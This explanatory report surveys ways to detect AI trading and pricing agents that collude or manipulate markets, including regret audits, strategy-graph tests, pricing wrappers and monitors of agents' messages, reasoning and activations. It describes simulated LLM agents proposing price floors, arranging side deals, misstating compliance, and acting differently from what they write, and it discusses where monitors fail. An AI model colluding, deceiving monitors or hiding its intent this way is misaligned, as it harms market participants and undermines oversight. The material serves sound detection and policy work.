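A spoofer who repeats the tactic is much easier to find. If one account is responsible for all 50 spoofing sequences, it triggers 45 alerts. If the false alerts fall at random on 500 other accounts, each gets about two, and on most days none reaches ten. An analyst who looks only at accounts with ten or more alerts would find the spoofer almost immediately.

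In real markets, false alarms tend to concentrate on the fastest dealers, who post and cancel the most orders, so the top of the list of suspects may consist largely of honest firms. Learning agents might add to these false alarms. Jonathan Hall notes in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) that high-frequency algorithms already submit small orders to see how the market responds. A rule based on cancellations could wrongly flag an agent that explores in this way.

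### Traders that learn to hold back

Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. His 2024 speech is a thought experiment about neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades. One imagined agent trades on what an asset is really worth. Such agents might make prices more accurate in normal times, but Hall expects they would come to resemble each other and sell together in a crisis.

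The other imagined agent studies the behaviour of other traders. It might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and start to amplify shocks. Hall points out that this tendency could stay hidden on ordinary days. Surveillance would then find nothing until a shock arrived. He also acknowledges that human traders have the same incentive, which regulators already address through market abuse rules.

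Hall cites *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, as evidence that trading agents can learn to collude. The paper describes a simulated market in which the speculators are reinforcement learners with private information about an asset. In some settings they earned almost as much as a full cartel would, although nobody had designed them to collude.

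A small example, much simpler than their model, shows what there is to gain. Two traders know that a share is worth \$12 more than its price. Every thousand shares that anyone buys push the price up by \$1, and both traders pay the final price. Trader $i$ earns

$$\pi_i=\big(g-\lambda(x_1+x_2+u)\big)\,x_i$$

where $g$ is the \$12 gap, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the traders' purchases in thousands of shares, $\lambda$ is the \$1 price effect and $u$ is the net buying of everyone else, which is random. If $u$ is zero, the results are as follows.

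| Behaviour | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | \$8.00 | \$16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | \$6.00 | \$18,000 each |
| One cheats | 4,500 and 3,000 | \$7.50 | \$20,250 and \$13,500 |

Holding back is profitable because the traders' own orders then move the price against them more slowly. Each could gain \$2,250 by cheating once, as in the pricing game. But each sees only the price, not the other's order, so whether a threat can deter cheating depends on how much random trading there is.

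Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that, where there is little random trading, the simulated speculators learn to threaten punishment: an unexpected price triggers a period of aggressive trading. In the example, a rise of \$7.50 in a quiet market instead of the expected \$6.00 shows that somebody cheated. If both traders then compete for two rounds, the cheater forgoes \$4,000, more than it gained by cheating.

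Heavy random trading hides a difference of \$1.50, so the threat fails. The simulated speculators still earned more than competitive profits, because a bias in how they learn made them too cautious. Random buying of another thousand shares costs a trader \$4,000 on an order for 4,000 shares but only \$3,000 on an order for 3,000, so bad luck hurts large orders more. A learner that loses heavily on a large order may stop placing such orders and so never discover that the loss was a fluke. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the learner repeats the order and soon corrects its estimate. The speculators therefore gradually stop placing aggressive orders, without any threat or any response to the other trader.

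The harm extends beyond the people on the other side of these trades. Hall reports that collusion in the simulation made prices less informative and the market less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price. In the example, the price stops \$6 short of the share's true value when the traders hold back and \$4 short when they compete.

### What surveillance of single traders would miss

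A surveillance system examining either trader in this example would find a genuine order for 3,000 shares that the trader never cancelled. Every feature in the spoofing table would look normal. During a punishment the orders would grow, which looks like healthy competition. The system would be right to report no spoofing, because the orders mislead nobody.

Comparing traders with each other would help only in part. If the speculators punish cheating, an investigator could look for several accounts that start trading aggressively together after an unexpected price, although it is hard to say whether prices can prove that this was punishment. There is no joint reaction to find if the speculators have only learned to be cautious. An investigator could still measure the damage across the market, for instance by checking how far prices move towards their eventual level after informed traders have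 acted. That would show that something was wrong, but it would not identify anyone who had broken a rule.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes more recent research by Dou and Goldstein, which suggests that informed AI speculators could also manipulate markets together. The speculators could coordinate to exploit positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

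Speculators can exploit such investors. Suppose that speculators buy 2,000 shares at the prices in the earlier example and push the price from \$100 to \$102. Feedback investors see the rise and buy 3,000 shares, which takes the price to \$105. The speculators then sell their 2,000 shares, and the price falls to \$103. They paid \$102 a share and received \$103, even though there was no news about the company. The scheme makes money only if the feedback investors buy more shares than the speculators did. If the feedback investors had bought only 1,000 shares, the speculators would have lost \$1 a share.

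Surveillance has a better chance of detecting this scheme than of detecting silent restraint, because the speculators leave a visible pattern of buying, a price rise and selling. But a spoofing rule would not flag it, because every order is real and trades. If ten agents each bought 200 shares, each might look unimportant on its own. The software would have to group accounts by the timing of their trades, and an analyst would then have to work out whether the agents were coordinating or were ten similar models reacting to the same data.

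Surveillance would still catch an AI agent that spoofed in the ordinary way, since the log would show the large order, the opposite trade and the cancellation. It could also flag a purchase shortly before a merger announcement, like the trades in the Apollo Research experiment, though proving that the agent had received a tip would require other evidence. It would miss misconduct in which several traders each do something innocent on its own, or in which they trade less aggressively than they could.

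### What regulators run and what they are building

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives in the United States, was late to acquire automated alerts. Markets Media's *CFTC Enhances Surveillance With Nasdaq Technology* (2025) reports that the agency replaced a 1990s system with software from the exchange operator Nasdaq, which gave it automated alerts and cross-market analysis for the first time. The DESK's *CFTC taps Nasdaq for market surveillance services* adds that the service uses comprehensive order book data and supports real-time analysis.

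The new software should help detect manipulation that a single exchange cannot, such as misleading orders in one market that benefit a position in another. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Enhances Fraud Detection Capabilities Using Nasdaq Surveillance Technology*, the CFTC expects the software to identify manipulation patterns that span several types of asset. Detecting collusive agents would be a different task, because it would require linking several traders who never communicate rather than one trader's activity across markets.

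The CFTC also has fewer people to review what the software finds. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, puts the agency's full-time staff at 543, down from 708 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The agency's chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress that automation and AI were making it more efficient. FedScoop reports a request for an extra \$11 million for the agency's data division in the 2027 fiscal year. In October 2026, Selig said the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). If AI takes over the first review of alerts, the agency will have to decide how much to trust the AI's assessments.

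Rules for the agents themselves are at an earlier stage. In January 2024, the CFTC asked market participants about their use of AI, and it issued a staff advisory that December (Johnson, 2025, *Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at George Washington University*). By 2026, Selig was meeting firms that wanted to build AI models into trading advice and exchange software. He raised the possibility of new rules, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

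The CFTC (2026) then announced a series of public forums, starting on 28 October with one on AI and "agentic finance". EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) describes an agenda with two sessions. The first covered how very capable AI might change trading, price formation and oversight. The second covered which existing requirements apply when an agent makes transactions on a participant's behalf, which matters for surveillance because an alert has to lead to somebody responsible. The agenda included no regulatory decision. At the forum, Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

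*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026), which covers Europe, Singapore and the United States, describes other agencies that use AI to monitor exposures and communications. Communications could provide the evidence of purpose that order data lack, if the traders communicate at all.

The Bank of England has concentrated on what many agents might do at once. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Its tone has since become more urgent. In April 2026 the Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was running simulations and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading. The tests focus on herding, in which many traders make the same move together, according to Insurance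 Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* warns that the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, in its assessment of financial stability, the Financial Policy Committee considered how agents at different institutions interact (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Herding, the danger that most concerns the Bank, need not break any rule, so even a perfect manipulation detector could miss it.

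Hall's 2024 proposals went well beyond watching orders. He wanted firms to train trading agents on the regulators' rule book, test them in simulated markets alongside other agents, and keep automatic loss limits and a person who can switch the agents off. He also wanted tests of whether an agent values compliance itself or has only learned to avoid being caught. Order data cannot distinguish these two kinds of agent, because they may place exactly the same orders on an ordinary trading day.

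## The case for auditing each pricing algorithm

A seller's own records can show how its customers responded when it tried other prices, which market data usually cannot. An audit uses such records, or experiments on the software itself, to test one agent against a stated standard of conduct. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) contains the best-developed proposal for pricing agents. It starts from the idea that a competing seller responds well to the market it faces, so an auditor can check whether the seller would have earned more by systematically replacing one of its prices with another. A seller that kept passing up such gains was not competing, whatever its reasons.

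This standard requires no evidence of contact between firms. That matters because regulators struggle to challenge prices that merely seem too high when sellers have neither threatened each other nor made a deal, as the economist Mallesh Pai points out in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). A firm can also meet the standard regardless of what its rivals do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, adds that an audit should let firms use information and optimise, not be onerous to comply with, and require data but not source code. Auditing sellers one at a time is practical, but it can miss agents that look normal individually but whose bids depend on each other, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*.

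### Measuring what a seller gave up

Hartline, Long and Zhang measure the missed profit with calibrated regret, which computer scientists also call swap regret. Suppose that a seller with a unit cost of $c$ charges $p_t$ in round $t$, and let $x_t(p)$ be the quantity it would have sold in that round at price $p$. A replacement rule $\sigma$ assigns a new price to each price the seller used. It might turn every 1.92 into 1.66, for example, and leave all other prices alone. Calibrated regret is the average gain per round from the best such rule:

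$$R=\max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

The standard requires a seller's regret to shrink towards zero as the rounds accumulate. It allows some regret at first, because a seller that is still learning will make mistakes.

The table applies the measure to the standard pricing game.

| Both sellers charge | Profit of each | Best replacement price | Profit at that price | Regret per round |
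|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.222 | 1.47 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 1.57 | 0.321 | 0.02 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1.66 | 0.410 | 0.07 |

Regret at the monopoly price is the one-period gain from cheating. As prices fall from the monopoly level toward the competitive level, regret falls faster than the harm to customers. Sellers that both charge 1.70 capture about 71% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, but their regret is about a quarter of what it would be at the monopoly price. An auditor who wants to catch moderate overcharging therefore needs a strict limit on regret.

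These calculations hold the rival's price fixed. A colluding seller could object that its rival would not have stayed at 1.92 after a cut to 1.66, and that the resulting price war would have cost more than the cut gained. In the standard game this objection is often correct, but it is not a defence under the audit. The prospect of punishment makes the high price worth keeping, so an auditor who took it into account would excuse collusion whenever the threat was strong enough to sustain it. Hartline, Long and Zhang treat outcomes that depend on such threats as collusive. They also consider it a problem when pricing algorithms learn to allow for their rivals' future reactions.

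Courts have been reluctant to go this far. In a 1988 opinion that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to ignore the likely reactions of its competitors when it sets prices. A limit on regret comes close to such an order. The best reply is that software can comply, because learning algorithms with vanishing calibrated regret have existed since the 2000s and work whatever the other sellers do.

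A badly designed algorithm can fail the audit without colluding. Supporters accept this because a profit-maximising firm has little reason to keep software that earns less than it could. A more serious problem is that the formula counts only the current round's profit and assumes a constant unit cost. A hotel with few rooms left, or a new shop trying to attract regular customers, has honest reasons to give up profit today. An auditor would have to adapt the formula to such markets.

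### Why the best single price is too weak a test

A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one price throughout:

$$R_{\text{single}}=\max_{p}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(p-c)\,x_t(p)-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Many common learning algorithms keep this regret low, but a seller with useful information can pass the test and still collude. Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and chooses the better deal. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

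Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could have earned from the best single price, so it passes the simpler test. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. Calibrated regret detects this because it evaluates each price separately.

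Examining each price separately also allows for honest differences in information. Hotels in a business district may all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher. Their prices rise and fall together, but each hotel can still have low calibrated regret if its weekday and weekend prices both suit demand.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the simpler test fails even when no seller has private information. Some learning algorithms choose prices by the total profit each price would have earned since the start. A rival can exploit such an algorithm by behaving one way for a long time and then changing, because the algorithm's choices still depend on profits from the earlier rounds. In the paper's example, both sellers charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than they would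 under competition. Neither has any lasting regret against the best single price, so both pass the test.

Even low calibrated regret does not protect a market if only some sellers have it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, describes how one seller can lead a rival to high prices without threatening it, even when the rival has vanishing calibrated regret. Hartline and colleagues reply that the first seller would itself have high regret and fail the audit. This reply works only if the auditor examines every important seller in the market.

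### The records and the data

The main obstacle is that nobody observes $x_t(p)$ for prices the seller did not charge. Hartline, Long and Zhang solve this with random variation in the seller's prices. For each round, the seller records the price it charged, the quantity it sold and the probability its algorithm gave to each possible price. The seller can use cryptography to show that it drew its price from those probabilities. It does not have to hand over its code, and the auditor does not need the rival's records.

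If $\pi_t(p)$ is the probability of charging $p$ in round $t$, the auditor estimates demand as

$$\hat{x}_t(p_t)=\frac{x_t(p_t)}{\pi_t(p_t)}$$

for the price that the seller charged, and as zero for every other price.

Suppose a seller charges 1.66 with a probability of 10% in each of 1,000 rounds while its rival stays at 1.92. It charges 1.66 about 100 times and sells about 62 units in those rounds. Dividing 62 by the probability of 0.1 gives 620 units, or 0.62 per round, which is what it would have sold on average had it always charged 1.66 against that rival. The estimate for a single round is very rough, but the errors cancel out over many rounds, even if the probabilities change.

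The auditor then sets a target level of regret, $r$, and adds a margin of error to the estimate. The seller passes if the total is no more than $2r$. A seller that has experimented too little has a large margin and fails, so the burden of proof is on the firm. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below $r$ will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret exceeds $2r$ under every plausible cost will almost certainly fail. The number of rounds that guarantees this is

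$$T=2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar{p}$ is the highest of them, $\underline{\pi}$ is the smallest probability the seller gives to any price, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error.

This is a lot of data. For the standard game with 15 prices of up to about 2, at least a 1% chance of each price, a target of 0.03 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 186 billion rounds. At one new price per second, that would take nearly 6,000 years. Catching sellers who charge 1.70 instead of 1.92 would require a target of about 0.008 and 14 times as much data. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and a real audit might need much less. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang describe the requirement as large and consider the method best suited to online markets with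 very frequent sales.

The experiments also cost the seller money. The seller can make almost any good algorithm auditable by charging a random price in a fixed share of rounds and letting the algorithm set the price in the others. If each of 15 prices has a 1% chance of being drawn at random in each round, the seller prices at random in 15% of rounds. The algorithm then needs about 18% more rounds to learn as much as it would without the random prices.

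### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 test requires the seller to have some chance of charging every possible price in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang point out that honest sellers may not want to do this. A shop may charge 2.99 but never 3.00, or avoid the number 13, and a firm may know that certain prices would be foolish. Their refined test allows sellers to leave out prices, but evaluates them under the least favorable assumptions about the missing prices.

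A seller normally sells no more at a higher price than at a lower one, and the test relies on this. If the seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much there as at the nearest lower price it did try. If it tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the highest demand possible. The result is pessimistic regret, the largest regret consistent with the records.

A seller in the standard game that charges 1.47 every time, as its rival does, sells about 0.47 units a round and earns 0.22. Because it has never charged 1.92, the auditor must allow that it might have sold 0.47 units at that price too and earned 0.43. Its true regret is zero, but its pessimistic regret is at least 0.21. Occasional trials at 1.92 would show that it sells only about 0.13 units at that price and earns 0.12. An honest seller therefore has to try enough other prices to show that the alternatives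 are worse, but it doesn't have to try them all.

No test that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret can be more lenient than this one. The refinement also helps firms that do not know their exact price probabilities. If an algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can replace those probabilities with how often it charged each price over a period. How to verify from the data that an algorithm changes slowly enough is still an open question.

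### When the auditor does not know the seller's costs

A high price may be a sign of weak competition or of high costs. To give the seller the benefit of the doubt, both versions of the audit set a range of plausible costs and use the one that makes the seller's regret smallest. In the standard game, the monopoly price of 1.92 would be the best response to a rival also charging 1.92 if the seller's unit cost were about 1.53 instead of 1. An auditor who could not rule out a cost of 1.53 would have to pass a seller charging that price. A cost of only 1.26 would justify a price of 1.70.

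Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested whether this can happen when nobody lies about costs. In the two-seller market from the earlier example, they gave each seller a simple Q-learning program with no memory of past prices. The programs were given the true costs, chose among 19 prices and competed for a million rounds. The researchers ran the experiment 100 times. In most runs, the prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55.

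The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would fail the seller, and one who thought 0.30 plausible would pass it. This comparison leaves out the margin of error. For a million rounds of such limited experimentation, the formal margin would exceed 100 in a market where no price is above 1, so an audit that included it would fail every seller.

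The remedy is to find out more about costs, which makes the audit more complicated. American antitrust law treats some conduct as illegal in itself and judges other conduct by its purpose and effects. Hartline, Wang and Zhang want failing the audit to be illegal in itself. They concede that where costs are uncertain, a regulator would also have to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry. Companies that sell pricing software could make this easier by logging the costs their customers enter. A firm could still enter a false cost, but investigators could then look for that false statement.

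### Inspecting the code or testing its responses

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties. Courts can in principle examine a program, whereas they cannot see a human manager's pricing strategy. An investigator could read the program's code or run it on invented market conditions to see, for example, whether it punishes a rival's price cut. The great advantage of this approach is that it could reveal threats that are never carried out because they deter rivals from cutting prices.

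Reading the code works best for software that follows written rules. It requires the firm to disclose valuable intellectual property and the regulator to hire experts. It may reveal little about learning algorithms. Hartline notes that the source code of Q-learning programs that learn to collude contains no sign of an intention to do so. The written instructions of a language-model agent can reveal just as little, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues.

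To have its algorithm run on test inputs, a firm must provide a working copy but doesn't have to explain how it works. A regulator could announce a standard set of tests and ban algorithms that fail, or design tests for each market. Hartline and colleagues object that no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of the situations an algorithm might face, and that the real market may differ from the simulated one. Software can also behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. A regret audit avoids these problems because it uses records from the actual market. But it covers only what happened, so a seller that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one would pass if it ended up using the competitive one.

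Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, developed a systematic way to test simple learning algorithms. The auditor takes frozen copies of both sellers' pricing policies and records what each would charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous period. The auditor then draws an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that would follow it. The resulting map shows how the sellers would return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

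When two sellers each choose among three prices, there are nine possible pairs of prices. In one competitive example, every pair leads directly to the competitive prices. In two collusive examples, seven of the nine pairs lead first to a punishment, in which both sellers charge the low price, and only then back to the higher price. The punishment is a bottleneck, which the auditor can measure by counting how many pairs have to pass through the most common intermediate pair.

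Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, each choosing from 15 prices, and varied how much weight the programs gave to future profit. The size of the bottleneck correlated with the collusion index at 0.67. In runs where the programs gave future profit the most weight and the index was above 0.8, a single price pair typically lay on the return path from 223 of the 224 others. An auditor can calculate the bottleneck's size without information about costs or demand, which avoids the main weakness of the regret audit.

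The method has other weaknesses. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no threshold that applies to every market, and they warn that a bottleneck may have an innocent cause. A policy that punishes a price cut forever can look competitive on the map, though the programs in their experiments almost never learned such a policy. The auditor also needs access to both sellers and must verify that the frozen copies match the software in use.

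The method is poorly suited to language-model agents. It assumes that a seller always gives the same answer in the same situation, but a language model's answers may vary. It also requires a manageable number of situations. Two sellers with 15 possible prices each and a memory of one period have 225 possible histories, and a memory of two periods raises this to 50,625. The GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' study were given up to 100 periods of history as well as their own notes. An auditor could easily test such an agent on selected price histories, but might miss the ones that trigger a punishment.

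### A wrapper that enforces low regret

Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner, who helped develop the missing-bids test, proposed in 2023 to prevent the problem instead of detecting it. Firms would have to place a second program, called a "pricing wrapper", between their pricing agent and the market. Hartline and colleagues classify this as a ban on pricing software without a wrapper.

The wrapper receives the agent's recommended price and the firm's past costs, prices and profits. It tries other prices to estimate what they would have earned. It mostly follows the agent's recommendations while they do well by this measure, but shifts towards another price when that price would have earned more. Existing learning methods can guarantee that regret eventually shrinks towards zero, whatever agent is inside. If both sellers in the standard game had wrappers, neither could keep charging 1.92 indefinitely,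 because 1.66 would be more profitable and each wrapper would shift towards it.

This demands more of firms than an audit does, since they give up some control over their prices and not just their records. The guarantee applies only in the long run. The wrapper would also override an agent that had a good reason to sacrifice profit today. Because the wrapper uses the firm's own cost figures, a firm could weaken it by overstating its costs.

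The wrapper suits language-model agents in one respect, because it treats the agent as a closed box. A regret audit could do the same. Firms seldom know how likely a language model was to choose each price, but ordinary software could replace the agent's price with a random one in a known share of periods. The auditor could then estimate demand from those periods alone. But in a run of 300 periods, the length that Fish and colleagues used, random pricing in 15% of periods would give only 45 observations, or three for each of 15 prices. The GPT-4 agents reached high prices within those 300 periods.

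### What regulators have done instead

No regulator is known to require a regret audit, a standard set of algorithm tests or a pricing wrapper. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and a bill in the US Senate would restrict communication between algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that such rules target the wrong thing.

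Hartline and colleagues base their argument on a proof that, in some games, an algorithm that keeps its calibrated regret low against a common type of learner inevitably earns more than any single fixed action would have earned. The extra profit comes from information that emerges as the two algorithms respond to each other. A rule against every implicit exchange of information would therefore prohibit some of the algorithms that the audit is meant to encourage. The proof uses specially constructed games, so it does not show how often this would happen in real markets. Instead of such a rule, Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators offer legal protection to algorithms that pass a test on their market data, and look more closely at software suppliers that pool sensitive information from competing firms.

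## The case for reading what agents write and compute

A regret audit can show that a seller passed up profit, but not why. When the seller is a person, investigators look for the reason in emails and testimony. Earlier pricing algorithms left no such evidence. A language-model agent writes messages, notes and a chain of thought as it works, and its operator may also be able to record the numbers inside the model while it writes. A message proposing a minimum price could support a cartel case, and a note about cancelling an order before anyone can trade with it could support a spoofing case.

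Reading an agent's plan can also reveal misconduct before it happens. Screens and regret audits need a history of bids or sales, but an agent often writes its plan before it acts, so a firm could hold an order back while a monitor reads the plan.

| Monitor | What it examines | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads messages and actions | Messages between agents, orders, prices | The message channel and the trading records |
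| Reader of chains of thought | Reasoning and private notes | The agent's full logs |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numerical states | The model itself, while it runs |

### Messages and orders

A language model can read a log of what agents said and did and return a suspicion score. In one series of simulated auctions, three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, traded for eight rounds. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. The agents could send messages, but their instructions did not suggest any use for them. Sellers openly proposed price floors, asked rivals not to undercut them and arranged to take turns at the best trades.

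OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored the illegality of each agent's conduct out of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71% and an older Grok model in 19%. The messages are strong evidence because the agents stated their plans in plain words, but the percentages are weaker because they depend on the judgement of o3 alone, which was also one of the models it judged and might share their errors.

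When sellers could not message each other, some agents made arrangements with a buyer instead. One seller repeatedly agreed to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so they would trade at 52. A monitor that looked only for agreements between sellers could miss such deals.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) added a monitor to a market in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at \$80 and five buyers valued it at \$100, which made \$90 the competitive price. In each of 30 rounds, a language model read the sellers' messages and scored them from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). The sellers knew they were being scored, and a score of 4 cut their later messages to five characters.

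The average trade price was \$86.24 with the monitor and \$90.52 without it. But when a message from a fictitious chief executive threatened to shut down sellers with poor margins, the price was about \$96 with or without the monitor. The experiment tested whether the monitor deterred sellers, not how accurate it was. The sellers had also read a warning that they could lose their trading licences, which may have lowered prices by itself.

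The best test of accuracy uses trading records. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed language models one marked order, with up to four records before it and four after. The models had to decide whether the order was part of a manipulation such as spoofing or wash trading, in which a trader buys and sells back and forth to create false activity.

In one case, the marked order was a cancelled offer to sell 1,856 shares. The same trader had cancelled six other large orders nearby and completed only two small ones, for 49 and 52 shares. All four models correctly called this spoofing. In another case, a trader bought 29 shares and then sold 39, while a different trader repeatedly bought and sold 300 shares at a time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable cleared the first trader, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged it.

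Luo and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The models' scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when neutral names replaced ones that hinted at each trader's role. The lower scores are the relevant ones, because exchange records contain no such hints. Even these probably overstate how well the models would do in a real market, since half of the marked orders were manipulative, a far larger share than in practice. A conventional classifier trained on the same kind of evidence also did better than the language models. There is therefore little reason to prefer a language model for order data alone, since its main advantage is that it can read text.

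Some of that text is public. Executives can signal to rivals in calls with investors, for example by announcing that they would cut capacity if the rest of the industry did the same. A language model could search thousands of transcripts for remarks that make more sense as messages to competitors than to shareholders. A competition authority could run this search without anyone's permission. The search might reveal contact between the people who deploy pricing agents, but not coordination that the agents reached on their own.

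### Reasoning and private notes

Pricing agents often have no message channel, so their notes and chains of thought may be the only text a monitor can read. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes two ways to score a chain of thought with a small language model. The first asks the model whether the agent was probably colluding and records the probability that the model's next word would be "Yes". The second asks the model to grade the collusion from 1 to 10. Agents explicitly told to collude wrote noticeably different reasoning, so a monitor can detect at least the blatant cases.

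The most informative accuracy figures come from *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of simulated traders. A language model monitored the traders' notes and reasoning for cooperation with rivals and plans to punish them. Two stronger models then checked 200 of its verdicts. The monitor had caught every case of cooperation or punishment that both stronger models recognised. Its precision was 86% for cooperation and 78% for punishment.

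Of these 200 responses, 175 came from traders without instructions to collude. The monitor flagged three of those 175 for cooperation, and neither stronger model agreed with any of the three flags, so the false-alarm rate was about 1.7%. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because the researchers deliberately included extra flagged responses. The perfect recall is less impressive, because all the confirmed cases came from the 25 responses by traders instructed to collude, whose plans were probably easy to recognise. The monitor found only 44% of the cases in which a trader was working out what its rival was doing, which is a subtler thing to detect.

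A monitor also should not take an agent's explanation at face value. In one trace that Luo and colleagues describe, a trader noted that a share had risen 15.4%, past the daily limit of 10%, then tried to sell at that price while stating that the order complied with the rules. In judging such orders, Claude Fable accepted more of the forbidden ones when it could see the trader's reasoning. Explicitly telling it to check each order against the rules reduced the error.

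An agent's messages can also differ from its trades. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) varied the wording of a collusive request to a trading agent. When the request was framed in terms of losses, the agent agreed to collude but did not make the trades. When it was framed in terms of blame, the agent made the trades without explicitly agreeing. A monitor that read only the messages would raise a false alarm in the first case and miss the collusion in the second. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) similarly argues that a monitor may recognise manipulation by several agents only by connecting their messages, requests and the state of the market over time.

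The best argument for reading text alongside market data is that each can clarify the other. A note about "keeping prices stable" is ambiguous by itself, as is a price that stays high. They are much stronger evidence together if the agent writes the note just before declining a profitable price cut. That evidence may still be insufficient, since Lee and Park conclude from tests on pricing agents that chain-of-thought monitoring cannot be the only safeguard.

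### Internal states

As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record these for agents that are colluding and agents that are not, then train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to tell the two apart. Because the probe uses activations, it does not depend on what an agent chooses to write.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, extended this method from single agents to groups and built NARCBench, a set of tests for such detectors. In its main test, four agents discuss a decision and then vote between two options. The researchers ran each of 50 scenarios, such as medical and financial decisions, once with honest agents and once with two of the four instructed to push the group towards the worse option. Those two could first agree on a plan in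 a private channel.

The probe learns a direction $d$ that separates colluders' activations from honest agents' activations. Agent $j$'s suspicion score measures how far its own activations $z_j$ point in that direction:

$$s_j=z_j\cdot d$$

The monitor then combines the four scores. Two of the simplest ways are to take the highest score, or to subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest:

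$$\text{peak}=s_{[1]},\qquad \text{split}=\frac{s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}}{2}-\frac{s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}}{2}$$

where $s_{[1]}$ is the highest score and $s_{[4]}$ the lowest. Some invented scores show why the choice matters.

| Group | Scores | Peak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 2.1, 1.8, 0.2, −0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Nobody colludes | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nobody colludes, but the topic raises every score | 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
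| All four collude | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

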